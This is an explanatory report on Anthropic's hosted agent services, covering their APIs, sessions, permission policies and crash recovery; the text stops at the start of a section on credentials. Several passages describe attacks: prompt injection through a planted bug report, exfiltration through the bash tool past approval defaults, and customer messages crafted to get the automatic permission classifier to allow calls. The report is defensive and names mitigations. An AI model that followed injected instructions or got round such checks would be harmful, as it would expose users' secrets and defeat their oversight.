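# Anthropic's Hosted Agents: Claude Managed Agents, Claude Code Routines and Ultrareview

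## What did Anthropic launch in April 2026?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. In April 2026 it launched three products in which Claude works on a task on Anthropic's servers, often for minutes or hours, while the user does something else. Claude Managed Agents lets developers build agents into their own software. The other two, routines and ultrareview, belong to Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic launched in 2025. A routine starts Claude Code automatically, for example every night. Ultrareview uses a group of agents to look for bugs in a code change.

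### The launch dates

Anthropic launched Managed Agents first, on April 8, as a public beta, open to developers in general but still subject to change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents to speed up AI agent development* (2026) described it that day as a cloud service for building AI agents. In its announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promised that teams would get to production ten times faster, in "days rather than months". The company published accounts from early customers but no measurement to support that figure. Two of those customers, the software companies Sentry and Atlassian, spoke of weeks instead of months.

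Routines followed on April 14 as a research preview, an earlier and less settled stage than a beta. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the user saves a prompt once, along with the code and outside services Claude may use. Claude Code then runs the prompt on a schedule, when another program calls it, or in response to an event. In one launch example, Claude takes the top entry from the team's bug list at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and submits a draft for a person to review. Developers were already automating Claude Code this way, but they had to manage the scheduling and the machines themselves.

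Anthropic announced ultrareview on April 16 alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released that day. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) has the same date. Anthropic added the command in version 2.1.111 of Claude Code and was improving it a day later, according to its *Changelog*. Anthropic's weekly digest, *What's new*, lists ultrareview as opening in public research preview in the week of April 20 to 24, although users had already had the command for several days.

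### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and results all have to fit inside it.

Developers reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A program sends a prompt and gets a reply. This exchange alone doesn't let the model open a file or run a command, so developers add tools by giving the model a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. When a tool would help, the model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the request and sends the result back to the model.

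An agent is a model that works towards a goal by repeating this exchange. Suppose that a developer asks one to repair a failing test. The work might go as follows:

1. The software sends Claude the instruction and the list of tools.
2. Claude replies with a call to run the tests.
3. The software runs them and returns the error message.
4. Claude asks for the file in which the error occurred, reads it and requests an edit.
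5. Claude asks for the tests again. If they pass, it replies with a summary and no further tool call, and the loop ends.

A program called the harness runs this loop. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering article about the service, describes the harness as the part that calls Claude and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. The harness also has to manage the context window, because a long task can produce more text than the window holds. One common method is compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary.

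Code that a model writes may be faulty or harmful, so careful developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and often restricted network access. Many sandboxes are containers, which package a program with everything it needs and separate it from the rest of the server. The server can start a new container quickly and discard it afterwards.

An agent needs a connection to each calendar, chat service or bug list it works with. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these connections. The operator of a service sets up an MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can call the server's functions. The "connectors" in Anthropic's consumer products are MCP connections.

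These connections also expose the agent to text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The model receives this material in the same context window as its legitimate instructions and may follow the attacker's instructions too. For example, an attacker could file a bug report that instructs the agent to copy a password into a public comment. A successful injection can do more damage when the agent has broader access and less supervision.

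### Coding terms

Much of the work people give these products is programming. A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Many teams keep theirs on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. To change something without affecting the main version, a developer creates a branch, a separate line of work in the same repository. When the branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version. Colleagues read the diff, a list of the lines that differ between the two versions, and comment before anyone accepts the proposal. Ultrareview examines a branch or a pull request at this stage.

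Webhooks and cron schedules can start work without a person. A webhook is a message that one service automatically sends to another when something happens. For example, GitHub can send one whenever somebody opens a pull request. A cron schedule, named after a Unix program, sets recurring times using five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday.

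According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), nothing runs between events, even though agents that start in these ways can look as if they never stop. When an event arrives, the agent does its work in a session (the transcript of messages and tool calls), and the software then saves what later runs will need.

### What developers had to build before

Anthropic opened Claude to outside developers in 2023. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), written by two of its engineers, describes three steps in which the company then expanded what it offers to people who build agents.

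The Messages API is the most basic of the three. One request produces one turn from the model, and the developer's application determines what happens next. This is enough for summarising a document or sorting a support ticket. The API is normally stateless, so it does not store the conversation and the application must send the whole history with every request. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a first request containing a two-word greeting uses 12 input tokens. The next request repeats the greeting and Claude's reply, adds one short question and uses 30. If an agent makes a hundred tool calls, the history grows in the same way with each call. A newer option, still in beta, lets the API store a conversation, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request.

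A developer who wanted an agent therefore had to write the harness and keep rewriting it as models changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish a task as its context window filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to their own harness to clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rush in this way, so the resets became unnecessary overhead. Developers who maintain their own harnesses have to find and remove such workarounds themselves, usually with less knowledge of the model than Anthropic has.

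The second step was the Claude Agent SDK (software development kit). Anthropic packaged Claude Code's well-tuned harness as a library for Python and TypeScript. Developers get the loop, the context management and tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. According to Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, the library runs "in your own process", on a machine the developer provides.

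The remaining difficulty was hosting. A task of several hours needs a server that stays up, a way to resume after an interruption, a safe place to run code, and a record of what the agent did. The agent also needs passwords or access tokens for the systems it works on, and the code it writes should not be able to read them. The SDK helps with some of this. For example, it can save a session to disk or outside storage and export records to a monitoring system. But the developer still has to set up and run the servers.

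In the third step, Managed Agents, the developer chooses the model, instructions, tools and limits, while Anthropic runs the harness and sandbox and stores the history. Notes published by AI Engineer (2026) on a talk at its World's Fair conference sort the products by the same two criteria, who supplies the harness and who supplies the deployment. The table breaks these down further.

| What an agent needs | Messages API | Claude Agent SDK | Claude Managed Agents |
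|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Harness | Developer | Anthropic, as a library | Anthropic |
| Servers for the harness | Developer | Developer | Anthropic |
| Sandbox | Developer | Developer | Anthropic, or the customer on request |
| Storage for the session history | Developer | Developer, with help from the library | Anthropic |
| Store for passwords and tokens | Developer | Developer | Anthropic |

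All three remain available, and Anthropic still recommends the Messages API to developers who want a custom loop and close control over it. Developers who use Managed Agents give up some of that control because Anthropic can change the harness between releases. Their session history also stays on Anthropic's servers until they delete it, so the service does not qualify for the company's zero data retention arrangement, which some customers require.

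Routines and ultrareview are finished features for Claude subscribers, who write a prompt or type a command and do not have to build an application.

### Status in December 2026

All three products are still in a trial stage. Managed Agents is in beta on every Claude model that supports it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, and every API account has access by default. Each request must include a label with the beta version's date, `managed-agents-2026-04-01`.

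The beta has changed a good deal since April, when developers had to request access to two features, one that let an agent direct other agents and one that had Claude check its work against the developer's criteria. That restriction now applies to two later additions. MCP tunnels connect the service to MCP servers inside a private network, and "dreaming" is a scheduled process that reviews past sessions to improve an agent's stored memory. On November 12 Anthropic also introduced a version that customers run in their own cloud or data centre. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes this version as a private beta.

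Ultrareview is still a research preview, and Anthropic warns that the feature, its price and its availability may change. The main command is now `/code-review ultra`, but the original `/ultrareview` also works wherever the feature is available.

Routines are also still a research preview, but Anthropic now calls them scheduled tasks, or cloud scheduled tasks in full. The old name remains in the web address, some users' menus, the `/routines` command and parts of the API. The new name can mislead, since a scheduled task may have no schedule and start only when another program calls it or something happens on GitHub. Claude Code also has a separate feature called Desktop scheduled tasks, which runs on the user's own computer, and Managed Agents has scheduled deployments. To avoid confusion, this report uses "routine" for the cloud feature that Anthropic launched on April 14.

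## What does a developer define, send and see?

A developer works with four kinds of object in the Managed Agents API. An agent is a saved configuration of a model, its instructions and its tools. An environment holds the settings for the sandbox where the agent works. A session is one run of the agent in an environment. Events are the messages that pass between the developer's application and the session. In Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Managed Agents*, the developer creates an agent and an environment, starts a session and then sends the task as an event.

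Suppose a software team wants an agent to repair its build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program and often tests it. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Yang, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on launch day, gives an agent a similar job. The agent has to fix planted bugs in a small code package until every test passes.

### The agent

An agent must have a name and a model. Most developers will also want some tools and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for every task. They can also connect MCP servers and add skills, which are files of specialist guidance the agent can consult when needed. According to Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the system prompt should cover the agent's general behaviour, and the task itself belongs in a user message. The build agent's system prompt might include instructions to make the smallest change that fixes the problem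 and not to delete tests. The team also connects GitHub's MCP server so the agent can comment on bug reports.

The service numbers an agent's versions from 1 and keeps the full history. Each update that changes something creates a new version. A developer can include the version number they last read in an update request, and the API will reject the request if someone else has changed the agent since then. If the request has no version number, the API applies it anyway, which can overwrite someone else's changes without warning.

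A new session uses the latest version unless the developer names another. A team can therefore try out version 5 while its customers stay on version 4. Anthropic's *Start a session* describes overrides, which change the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers or skills for one session without creating a new version. An override replaces the whole setting, so a developer who wants to add one tool must list all the others again.

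Developers can also archive an agent they no longer need. This is permanent. No new session can use the agent, but existing sessions continue.

### Tools

Anthropic's *Tools* lists eight built-in tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `bash` | Runs commands in a shell, the text interface of the sandbox's operating system |
| `read` | Reads a file |
| `write` | Writes a file |
| `edit` | Replaces one piece of text in a file with another |
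| `glob` | Finds files whose names match a pattern |
| `grep` | Searches text for a pattern |
| `web_fetch` | Fetches the content of a web address |
| `web_search` | Searches the web |

Adding the built-in toolset gives the agent all eight tools, but the developer can turn off any of them. The build agent probably doesn't need the web, so the team turns off the two web tools.

If a tool's output exceeds 100,000 characters (about 25,000 tokens), as the log of a failed build can, the service saves it to a file in the sandbox. Claude receives a preview and the file's location, and can then read or search the rest.

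MCP servers supply further tools, and developers can define custom tools, which run in the developer's own application. The build team could use one to look up which engineer is on call, for example. Anthropic considers the description by far the most important factor in how well a custom tool works, and recommends at least three or four sentences.

### The environment

An environment specifies which software packages to install in the sandbox and which internet addresses the sandbox can reach. Many sessions can use the same environment, but each gets its own new Linux container, and they don't share files. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists limits of 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space, which may be too little to build a large project.

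Environments have no version numbers, so a team that always runs version 4 of its agent can still get different results after a colleague changes the environment. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* therefore advises teams that often update an environment to keep their own record of the changes.

### Sessions and events

To create a session, the application sends the identifiers of an agent and an environment. It can also attach files or a GitHub repository. For a repository, the developer supplies its address and an access token, and can choose a branch or commit (a saved version of the code). According to Anthropic's *Sessions*, the service copies the repository into a folder under `/workspace` unless the developer chooses another location.

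The service starts preparing the sandbox as soon as the session exists, but the agent does nothing until it receives a task. The application can send the task separately or include it in the request that creates the session. That request can contain up to 50 initial events. If any is invalid, the API rejects the whole request and creates no session.

Most event names have two parts, as in `user.message`. The first part shows the kind of event:

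- `user` events come from the developer's application. They include tasks, approvals and interruptions.
- `agent` events contain Claude's messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls.
- `session` events show changes of status, errors and usage.
- `span` events mark when an activity such as a model request starts and ends, so that developers can measure its duration and token use.

An application can follow a session through a stream, a connection that delivers events as they occur. Anthropic's *Session event stream* tells developers to open the stream before they send the task, because the stream delivers only events that occur after it opens. If the connection drops, the application opens a new stream, downloads the stored history and skips the second copy of any event that appears in both.

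Claude's text normally arrives only when a model request is complete. An application can request previews to display the text as Claude writes it. The service stores the complete message but not the previews.

### A build repair, event by event

The team has created the agent, the environment and a session with a copy of its repository. The build fails because someone renamed a function and missed one of the places that use it. A simplified history of the repair might contain these events:

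| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| `user.message` | "The build fails. Find the cause, fix it and run the build again." |
| `session.status_running` | The agent starts work |
| `agent.tool_use` | `bash`: run `make build` |
| `agent.tool_result` | Error: `report.py` cannot import `parse_date` from `dates.py` |
| `agent.tool_use` | `grep`: search `dates.py` for functions with `parse` in the name |
| `agent.tool_result` | One match, `parse_day` |
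| `agent.tool_use` | `edit`: replace `parse_date` with `parse_day` in `report.py` |
| `agent.tool_result` | The edit succeeded |
| `agent.tool_use` | `bash`: run `make build` |
| `agent.tool_result` | The build succeeds and all tests pass |
| `agent.message` | A summary of the cause and the fix |
| `session.status_idle` | Stop reason: `end_turn` |

The application sent only the first event, and Anthropic's harness ran the rest of the loop.

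The stop reason `end_turn` shows that the agent has stopped, but not that the build works. The history would end the same way if Claude had given up and explained why. The team should therefore run the build before accepting the change. Developers can also use a feature called outcomes to supply criteria that the service uses to check the result.

### Session states

A session always has one of four statuses. Anthropic's *Session operations* defines them as follows:

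| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `running` | The agent is working |
| `idle` | The agent is waiting for input |
| `rescheduling` | A temporary error has occurred and the service is trying again automatically |
| `terminated` | The session has ended because of an error it could not recover from, or because someone archived it |

The event for a temporary error has a slightly different name, `session.status_rescheduled`.

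A session that completes its work becomes idle and does not terminate. The developer can send another message hours later, and the agent continues with the same conversation and files. But a session also becomes idle when it needs an approval, so an application has to check the stop reason as well as the status. There are three stop reasons:

- `end_turn` means that the agent finished its turn or that someone interrupted it.
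- `requires_action` means that at least one tool call needs an answer from the application.
- `budget_reached` means that the session has reached a spending limit, which the developer can set only when creating it. New messages do not restart the work. The developer has to change the limit to more than the session has already cost, or remove it.

The sample program in Anthropic's introductory guide doesn't make this check. It prints "Agent finished" whenever the session becomes idle. This works in the guide because the agent uses only built-in tools that need no approval. In an application with approvals, the same code would print that message while the agent was still waiting for a person to respond. A session can also be idle while other agents it started still have work to do.

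Archiving a session keeps its history but prevents new events. Deleting it permanently removes the history, the sandbox and any files the agent produced, so developers should download what they need first. They cannot archive or delete a running session.

### Interrupting and redirecting the agent

A developer can send another `user.message` while the agent is working, and it waits in a queue behind earlier events. To stop the agent sooner, the application sends `user.interrupt`, usually with a new message in the same request.

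Suppose that a developer sees the agent editing `report.py` and decides that `dates.py` should have its old function name back. The application sends an interrupt and a message with the new instruction. Three things then happen:

1. The service applies the interrupt. If Claude is writing a response, it stops immediately. If a tool is running, such as a long build, the interrupt can take longer.
2. The interrupt appears on the stream and the session becomes idle. The stop reason is `end_turn`, the same as for a turn that ended normally.
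3. The agent starts a new turn with the developer's message.

Developers can also change what the agent is allowed to do in an existing session. Once the session is idle, they can replace its list of tools or MCP servers, including the approval rules, without affecting other sessions. Edits to the saved agent apply only to future sessions.

The original system prompt is fixed for the whole session. On Claude Opus 4.8 and newer models, an application can add to it with a `system.message` event. Anthropic suggests this for revised constraints or for information that becomes available during the work. The build team could use it to tell the agent that nobody may change a certain folder until the next release.

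### Permission policies

A permission policy determines whether a tool call needs approval. Developers can set one policy for a whole toolset and different ones for individual tools. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three:

- With `always_allow`, the call runs immediately.
- With `always_ask`, the session pauses until the application approves or denies the call.
- With `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each call. It runs a call that it classes as safe and denies one that it classes as high-risk. If it cannot classify the call either way, the session pauses for approval.

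Built-in tools default to `always_allow`, and tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`. The MCP default is stricter because the operator of an MCP server can add new tools at any time, and an agent could otherwise start using a tool that the developer had never seen. The built-in toolset is a fixed list, and six of its eight tools work inside the sandbox.

However, these defaults can give a false sense of security, because the `bash` tool can also send requests to outside services, and environments that developers create through the API have almost unrestricted internet access by default. The build agent would need approval to post a comment through GitHub's MCP server, but it could use `bash` to send data to another website without approval. The team can prevent this by restricting network access or requiring approval for `bash`.

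#### How an approval works

After the build repair, a developer asks the agent to describe the fix in a comment on GitHub. The exchange has four steps:

1. Claude calls the comment tool. An `agent.mcp_tool_use` event appears on the stream with the proposed text and the value `ask`, which shows that the call needs approval.
2. The session becomes idle with the stop reason `requires_action`. The event includes the identifier of the waiting call.
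3. The application shows the text to a person and returns the decision in a `user.tool_confirmation` event, with the result `allow` or `deny`. A denial can include an explanation.
4. The session continues. If the person approved the call, the service posts the comment. If not, Claude receives the explanation and can try something else.

The session waits indefinitely for an answer, so an agent that asks for approval at 2 a.m. makes no progress until someone replies. A developer can set up a webhook to alert the team when a session pauses.

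An agent that asked for approval before every command would be slow and tiresome, so developers have to choose where approval matters most. One natural place is just before a change that affects other people. *Build an SRE incident response agent with Claude Managed Agents* (Bhat, 2026) describes an agent that responds to faults in a live system. It reads the logs, finds the cause and opens a pull request with a fix on its own, but it needs a person's approval to merge it.

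#### Automatic decisions

A toolset uses `auto` only if the developer selects it. The server evaluates a call based on the tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for, so it may allow a command in one session and deny it in another. In an example from Anthropic, the server denies a `bash` command that would delete a folder of reports.

After a denial, the agent receives an error message and the session continues. The application cannot override the denial, and the API returns an error if it tries to approve the call.

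The server takes a user's intentions only from messages that the application sends as `user.message`, not from web pages or tool results, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. But many applications also send their own customers' messages as `user.message`, and the server treats these as the user's intentions too. A malicious customer could therefore write a message that leads the server to allow a call it would otherwise deny. Anthropic advises developers to use `always_ask` for any tool that such a customer shouldn't control without review.

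#### Custom tools

Permission policies do not apply to custom tools, because the developer's application runs them. When Claude requests a custom tool, the application receives an `agent.custom_tool_use` event and returns the result in a `user.custom_tool_result` event. Any check has to be in the application's code. For example, if the build team adds a custom tool that releases software to customers, the service will not prompt anyone to confirm the release, so the application must do so before it runs the tool.

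### Tracing in the Console

Developers can inspect sessions in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for API customers. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, only users with the Developer or Admin role can open the session viewer. The viewer has a timeline, a transcript and a side panel. The transcript includes each tool call with its input and result, so the build team can see the exact error message, the edit and the second build. The side panel shows every event in its original form, the cost so far, the attached files and how often each tool failed.

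The viewer has gained features since the early beta. Anthropic's older documentation mentions only a list of sessions, a chronological view of events and their token use, and details of tool calls. Companies can now also send records of turns, model requests and tool calls to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data.

Tracing does not show the content of Claude's extended thinking, the reasoning it can do before it replies. The transcript marks when this happens with an `agent.thinking` event, but according to Anthropic's *Reference*, the event only signals progress and does not contain the thinking. In the build example, the team could see that Claude changed `report.py` and not `dates.py`, but it could not read the reasoning behind that choice unless Claude explained it in a message.

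Anthropic's model policies can also require the service to withhold part of a message. A placeholder then appears in the history, with no information about what is missing.

To make a session easier to follow, Anthropic suggests using the system prompt to ask the agent to summarise what it did and found. Claude's summary may be wrong or incomplete, but developers can check it against the recorded tool calls.

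## How does a session survive a crash?

Some sessions run for hours, and a server can fail in that time. Managed Agents keeps the harness, the sandbox and the session log separate, so the service can replace a broken harness or sandbox and continue from the log, which Anthropic's first version could not do.

### The first design

Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session history in a single container. This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between separate services. It also suited the models of the time, which could not yet manage several working environments at once.

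The drawback was that if the container failed, everything failed with it, including the session. Engineers sometimes call a server like this a "pet" because they have to repair it when it fails. They call servers they can discard and replace "cattle". Anthropic's engineering article about the service says the company had "adopted a pet".

Stuck sessions were also hard to diagnose. The engineers could see only the stream of events from the container, where a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, someone had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held the customer's data as well, so in practice the engineers could not debug these sessions.

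A third problem affected customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their own private cloud networks. The harness was built to run in the same container as everything Claude worked on, so these customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. The shared container was also a security risk, because it put passwords and access tokens next to code that Claude had written.

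Developers who host the Claude Agent SDK on their own servers still have to handle some of this. Anthropic's hosting guide for the SDK describes each running agent as a long-lived process that depends on a shell, a working folder and session files on the local disk.

### Three separate parts

Anthropic then split the container's contents into three parts. Its engineers call Claude and the harness the "brain", and the sandbox and other tools the "hands".

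| Part | What it does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Calls Claude and routes its tool calls | A new harness reads the log and continues |
| Sandbox | Runs code and holds the working files | The service can set up a new one |
| Session log | Records every event in order | The other two have nothing to recover from |

The log is append-only, meaning the service adds new entries but does not change old ones. Recovery now depends on this log. Anthropic describes it as durable, but the engineering article does not explain how the company stores or copies it.

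The engineers compare the design to an operating system. A program can use the same `read` command on a 1970s disk and a modern drive because the operating system hides the difference. Similarly, Anthropic wants to be able to replace the harness or the sandbox without changing how the parts communicate.

### The six interfaces

The article names six functions that connect the parts:

| Interface | What it does | Example from the build repair |
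|---|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool and returns text | Runs `make build` and returns the import error |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a sandbox from a standard recipe | Starts a container with a copy of the repository |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log | Records the edit to `report.py` |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session | Replaces a harness that has crashed |
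| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session's event log | Gives the new harness the history so far |
| `getEvents()` | Retrieves selected parts of the log | Fetches the first error message again |

These functions are internal to the service. Developers use the public API to create sessions and to send and list events, and Anthropic's software handles everything else.

The harness calls every tool through `execute`, sending a name and an input and receiving text, whether the tool is a shell command, a function on an MCP server or a custom tool. It needs no special code for the machine that runs the tool, which could be a container, a phone or, as the article suggests, a Pokémon emulator. One harness can use several sandboxes, and one agent can pass a sandbox to another agent. The shared interface also lets customers supply their own sandbox while Anthropic runs the harness.

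The harness writes events to the log with `emitEvent` throughout the session, so if the harness crashes after an hour, the log already contains that hour's events.

### If the sandbox dies

In the build repair, Claude replaced `parse_date` with `parse_day` in `report.py` and then ran the build again. Suppose that the container dies during this second build. Recovery should go as follows:

1. The harness has called `execute` to run `make build`, but the container stops before it returns a result.
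2. The harness treats the failure as a tool error and passes it to Claude.
3. Claude decides whether to try again. If it does, the service uses `provision` to set up a new container.
4. Claude runs the build in the new container.

The harness and the log were outside the container, so Claude still has the whole conversation. Its working files are less secure.

#### Do the files come back?

When a session becomes idle, the service saves a checkpoint of its sandbox, so the sandbox's contents survive a pause. According to Anthropic's page on session events, the checkpoint includes the file system, the installed packages and any files the agent created.

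But the build repair has not paused, and Anthropic does not document any checkpoint during a turn. It also does not document whether a replacement container starts from the last checkpoint or from the standard recipe, which probably resembles the setup for a new session, with a fresh copy of any attached repository.

Claude would probably lose any changes it had made to files since the last pause, though this is an inference from the documentation and hasn't been tested. In the example, the new container would hold the original `report.py`, and the build would fail with the same import error. Claude could find its earlier edit in the conversation and repeat it with a few extra tool calls.

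A longer task could lose much more, such as three hours an agent spent converting data or installing software by hand. The log would contain the agent's commands, but running them again would take time and might give different results, for example if a command downloads the latest version of a package.

Developers can limit the work lost in a crash by having the agent regularly push its commits to a branch on GitHub, which keeps a copy of the code outside the sandbox. They can also divide a long task into several messages, because the session becomes idle between messages and the service saves a checkpoint each time.

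### If the harness dies

Now suppose that the sandbox is fine but the harness crashes just after Claude's search has found `parse_day`. The log contains the developer's message, the failed build and the search result. The service then does three things:

1. It starts a new harness with `wake`.
2. The new harness retrieves the log with `getSession`.
3. The harness continues from the last event. It sends Claude the history, and Claude requests the edit.

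The new harness needs nothing from the old one. The sandbox is separate and still has its files, so this crash should delay the developer only briefly.

A crash can also interrupt Claude mid-reply. According to Anthropic's *Stream Events*, a model request that ends early because of an error produces no final event. An application that displays previews could therefore show half a sentence that never becomes a stored message. The new harness would presumably have to repeat the request, and Claude might word its reply differently or choose a different next step.

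Developers may see little of this beyond the `rescheduling` status and an error event that shows whether the service is retrying. Anthropic does not list which internal failures cause this status, so a harness crash may not always show up this way.

If the service can't recover a session, the developer can still read its history but has to start a new session to continue. The new session won't have any unsaved work from the old one.

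#### Could an action happen twice?

The log records a tool call and its result as two separate events, and a crash can fall between them. Suppose that a person has approved a comment on GitHub:

1. The log already contains Claude's call to the comment tool.
2. The service sends the call, and GitHub publishes the comment.
3. The harness crashes before it records the result.

The log now ends with a call and no result. It would look the same if the harness had crashed before sending the comment, so the log alone doesn't show whether the comment exists. If the new harness sends the call again, the comment may appear twice. If it continues as though the first attempt had worked, the comment may never appear. It could also report an error to Claude, which might then try again.

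According to Anthropic's article, the new harness resumes from the last event, but the article gives no rule for handling an unfinished call. The documentation does not guarantee that each action will happen exactly once either. Under this design, an action could therefore be repeated, though Anthropic has not reported any cases.

A dead sandbox can cause the same confusion. If a command uploads code to GitHub and the container dies before reporting success, Claude receives an error even though the upload worked. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that when customers run the sandboxes, a second worker can take over tasks from one that has stopped responding. The first worker may already have finished part of the job.

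Many actions are harmless to repeat. Running a build twice usually wastes only a few minutes, but a second payment, email or software release is more serious.

If the developer's application returns two results for the same custom tool call, the second has no effect. This keeps the session consistent, but it can't undo a repeated action, such as a second payment. The application should therefore save each call's identifier and result. If it crashes and reconnects to a paused session, it can then look up which calls still need an answer and check whether it has already carried them out.

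This record doesn't help if Claude makes a new call for the same purpose, because the new call has a different identifier. A tool is safer if it has the same effect however often it runs. For example, running "release version 12" again does no harm if version 12 is already live, whereas running "release the next version" again could release version 13. To avoid duplicate comments, the developer can tell the agent to check whether its comment is already there before posting.

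### The log and the context window

After a crash, the new harness has the full log, but the log may not fit in Claude's context window. The harness can use compaction, which Anthropic's overview of the service lists among its built-in features. It can also trim the context, for example by removing old tool results.

Both methods discard text from Claude's context, and it is hard to predict what Claude will need later. Suppose that early in a large repair of 300 tool calls, a build prints a warning about an outdated library. The warning seems unimportant, so the summary leaves it out. Two hours later, the library turns out to be the cause of the last failing test, but the warning is no longer in Claude's context and is lost unless the system kept another copy.

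In Managed Agents, compaction changes what Claude receives but does not delete the original events. According to Anthropic's reference pages, an `agent.thread_context_compacted` event marks the point where it happened. The differences are as follows:

| | Context window | Session log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Holds what Claude can use in its next reply | Keeps the history of the session |
| Size | Limited by the model | Can exceed the context window |
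| Effect of compaction | A summary replaces older messages | The original events remain |
| How long the content lasts | Until the harness removes it | Until the developer deletes the session |

The harness can use `getEvents` to retrieve part of the history by position. It can resume where it last stopped reading, go back a few events to see what led up to a problem, or reread the events before a particular action. In the example, it could fetch the early build output and put the warning back into Claude's context. It can also rearrange or shorten what it retrieves before passing it to Claude.

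Once an event has dropped out of the context window, Claude can use it only if something retrieves it from the session log, and the text then takes up space in the window again. None of the eight built-in tools reads the log, so the harness probably decides which old events matter, although Anthropic has not published the rules it follows. A developer who notices that Claude has lost an important detail can find it in the event history and include it in a new message.

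Agent developers already commonly used external stores to work around context window limits and recover from failures, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment*. Earlier research had also tried keeping a long text outside the model's context and letting the model search it by writing code. Anthropic builds the store into the service and uses the same log for crash recovery, context and tracing.

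### A faster first response

The split also shortened the time to first token, which Anthropic measures from when a session accepts work to when it produces the first token of its response. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only one session in twenty exceeds, fell by more than 90%.

In the first design, Claude could not start until its container was ready. Every session had to copy the repository, start the software and fetch any waiting events, even if the user's question needed no tools. After the split, the harness no longer needed its own container, so it could read the waiting events from the log and call Claude immediately. The service created a sandbox only when Claude requested one.

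This may also explain why the slowest sessions improved most. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Claude takes 2 seconds to produce its first token. If setting up the container adds 3 seconds, removing that step cuts the wait from 5 seconds to 2, or by 60%. If a large repository makes the setup take 28 seconds, the wait falls from 30 seconds to 2, or by 93%.

Anthropic did not publish the times in seconds, the number of sessions, the tasks or the model it used. Developers can't tell from the percentages whether users had been waiting two seconds or two minutes. The figures also don't measure how long a whole task takes. In the build repair, Claude can start thinking sooner, but it still needs a working container before it can run `make build`.

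Anthropic has since changed when the sandbox starts. In the April design, the harness requested a sandbox only when it needed one, so the first tool call might have to wait. By June, according to Anthropic's article on the development of its agent products, the sandbox started while Claude was already reasoning, and sessions that used no tools skipped it. According to Anthropic's current guide to starting a session, the service begins setting up the sandbox as soon as the session exists, so that the first tool call does not have to wait. The guide mentions no exception for sessions without tools.

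This newer arrangement should keep the faster first response, because Claude still doesn't have to wait for the container, but Anthropic probably prepares some sandboxes that nobody uses. The June article repeats the April percentages, so they are not a separate measurement of the current system.

### Harnesses that go out of date

Anthropic made the split partly because of crashes and partly so that it could replace the harness as Claude improved. Its engineers argue that every harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do on its own and these assumptions become outdated.

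Bhat and He's (2026) main example is the context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed but that made Claude Opus 4.5 work less well. In *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces*, they reported that the newer model didn't need the resets, which wasted effort, slowed the agent down, and sometimes discarded cached context that the service could have reused.

The single container was another such assumption. It made sense when models could work in only one environment, but it held back later models that could choose between several. If the container failed, the agent also lost its progress in every other environment it was using.

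Moving a rigid harness to a new model can take weeks or months, according to Bhat and He, while the time between model releases is getting shorter. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the interfaces fixed and change what is behind them. It calls the result a "meta-harness", a system that can run many harnesses, such as Claude Code or a specialised harness for a narrow field.

The interfaces contain assumptions too. Anthropic expects that Claude will still need a stored history and a place to run code, and that developers will want many agents and sandboxes. These assumptions are broader than a rule about when to reset the context, so they may last longer. In a small example of the approach working, Anthropic changed when sandboxes start, and developers still create a session from an agent and an environment.

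The context-reset example shows that a harness can become outdated from one model to the next, but developers can fix this by updating their own harness, without Anthropic hosting it. Anthropic's advantage is that it can test its harness with each new model and update it for all its customers at once.

That convenience gives customers less control over changes. A team can keep its agent on version 4, but session settings do not include a harness version. If Anthropic changes how the harness summarises old messages, the same agent may behave differently the next day. Teams that depend on consistent results should repeat their tests regularly, even when they have changed nothing themselves.

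## How are secrets kept from the agent, and what can still go wrong?

An agent reads text from strangers and runs code it has just written, so an attacker could steal any credential the agent can reach, such as a password, API key or access token. Managed Agents lets developers keep credentials outside the sandbox, and the service adds them to requests later. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't copy these credentials but can still misuse the access they give.

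### Why Anthropic moved the credentials

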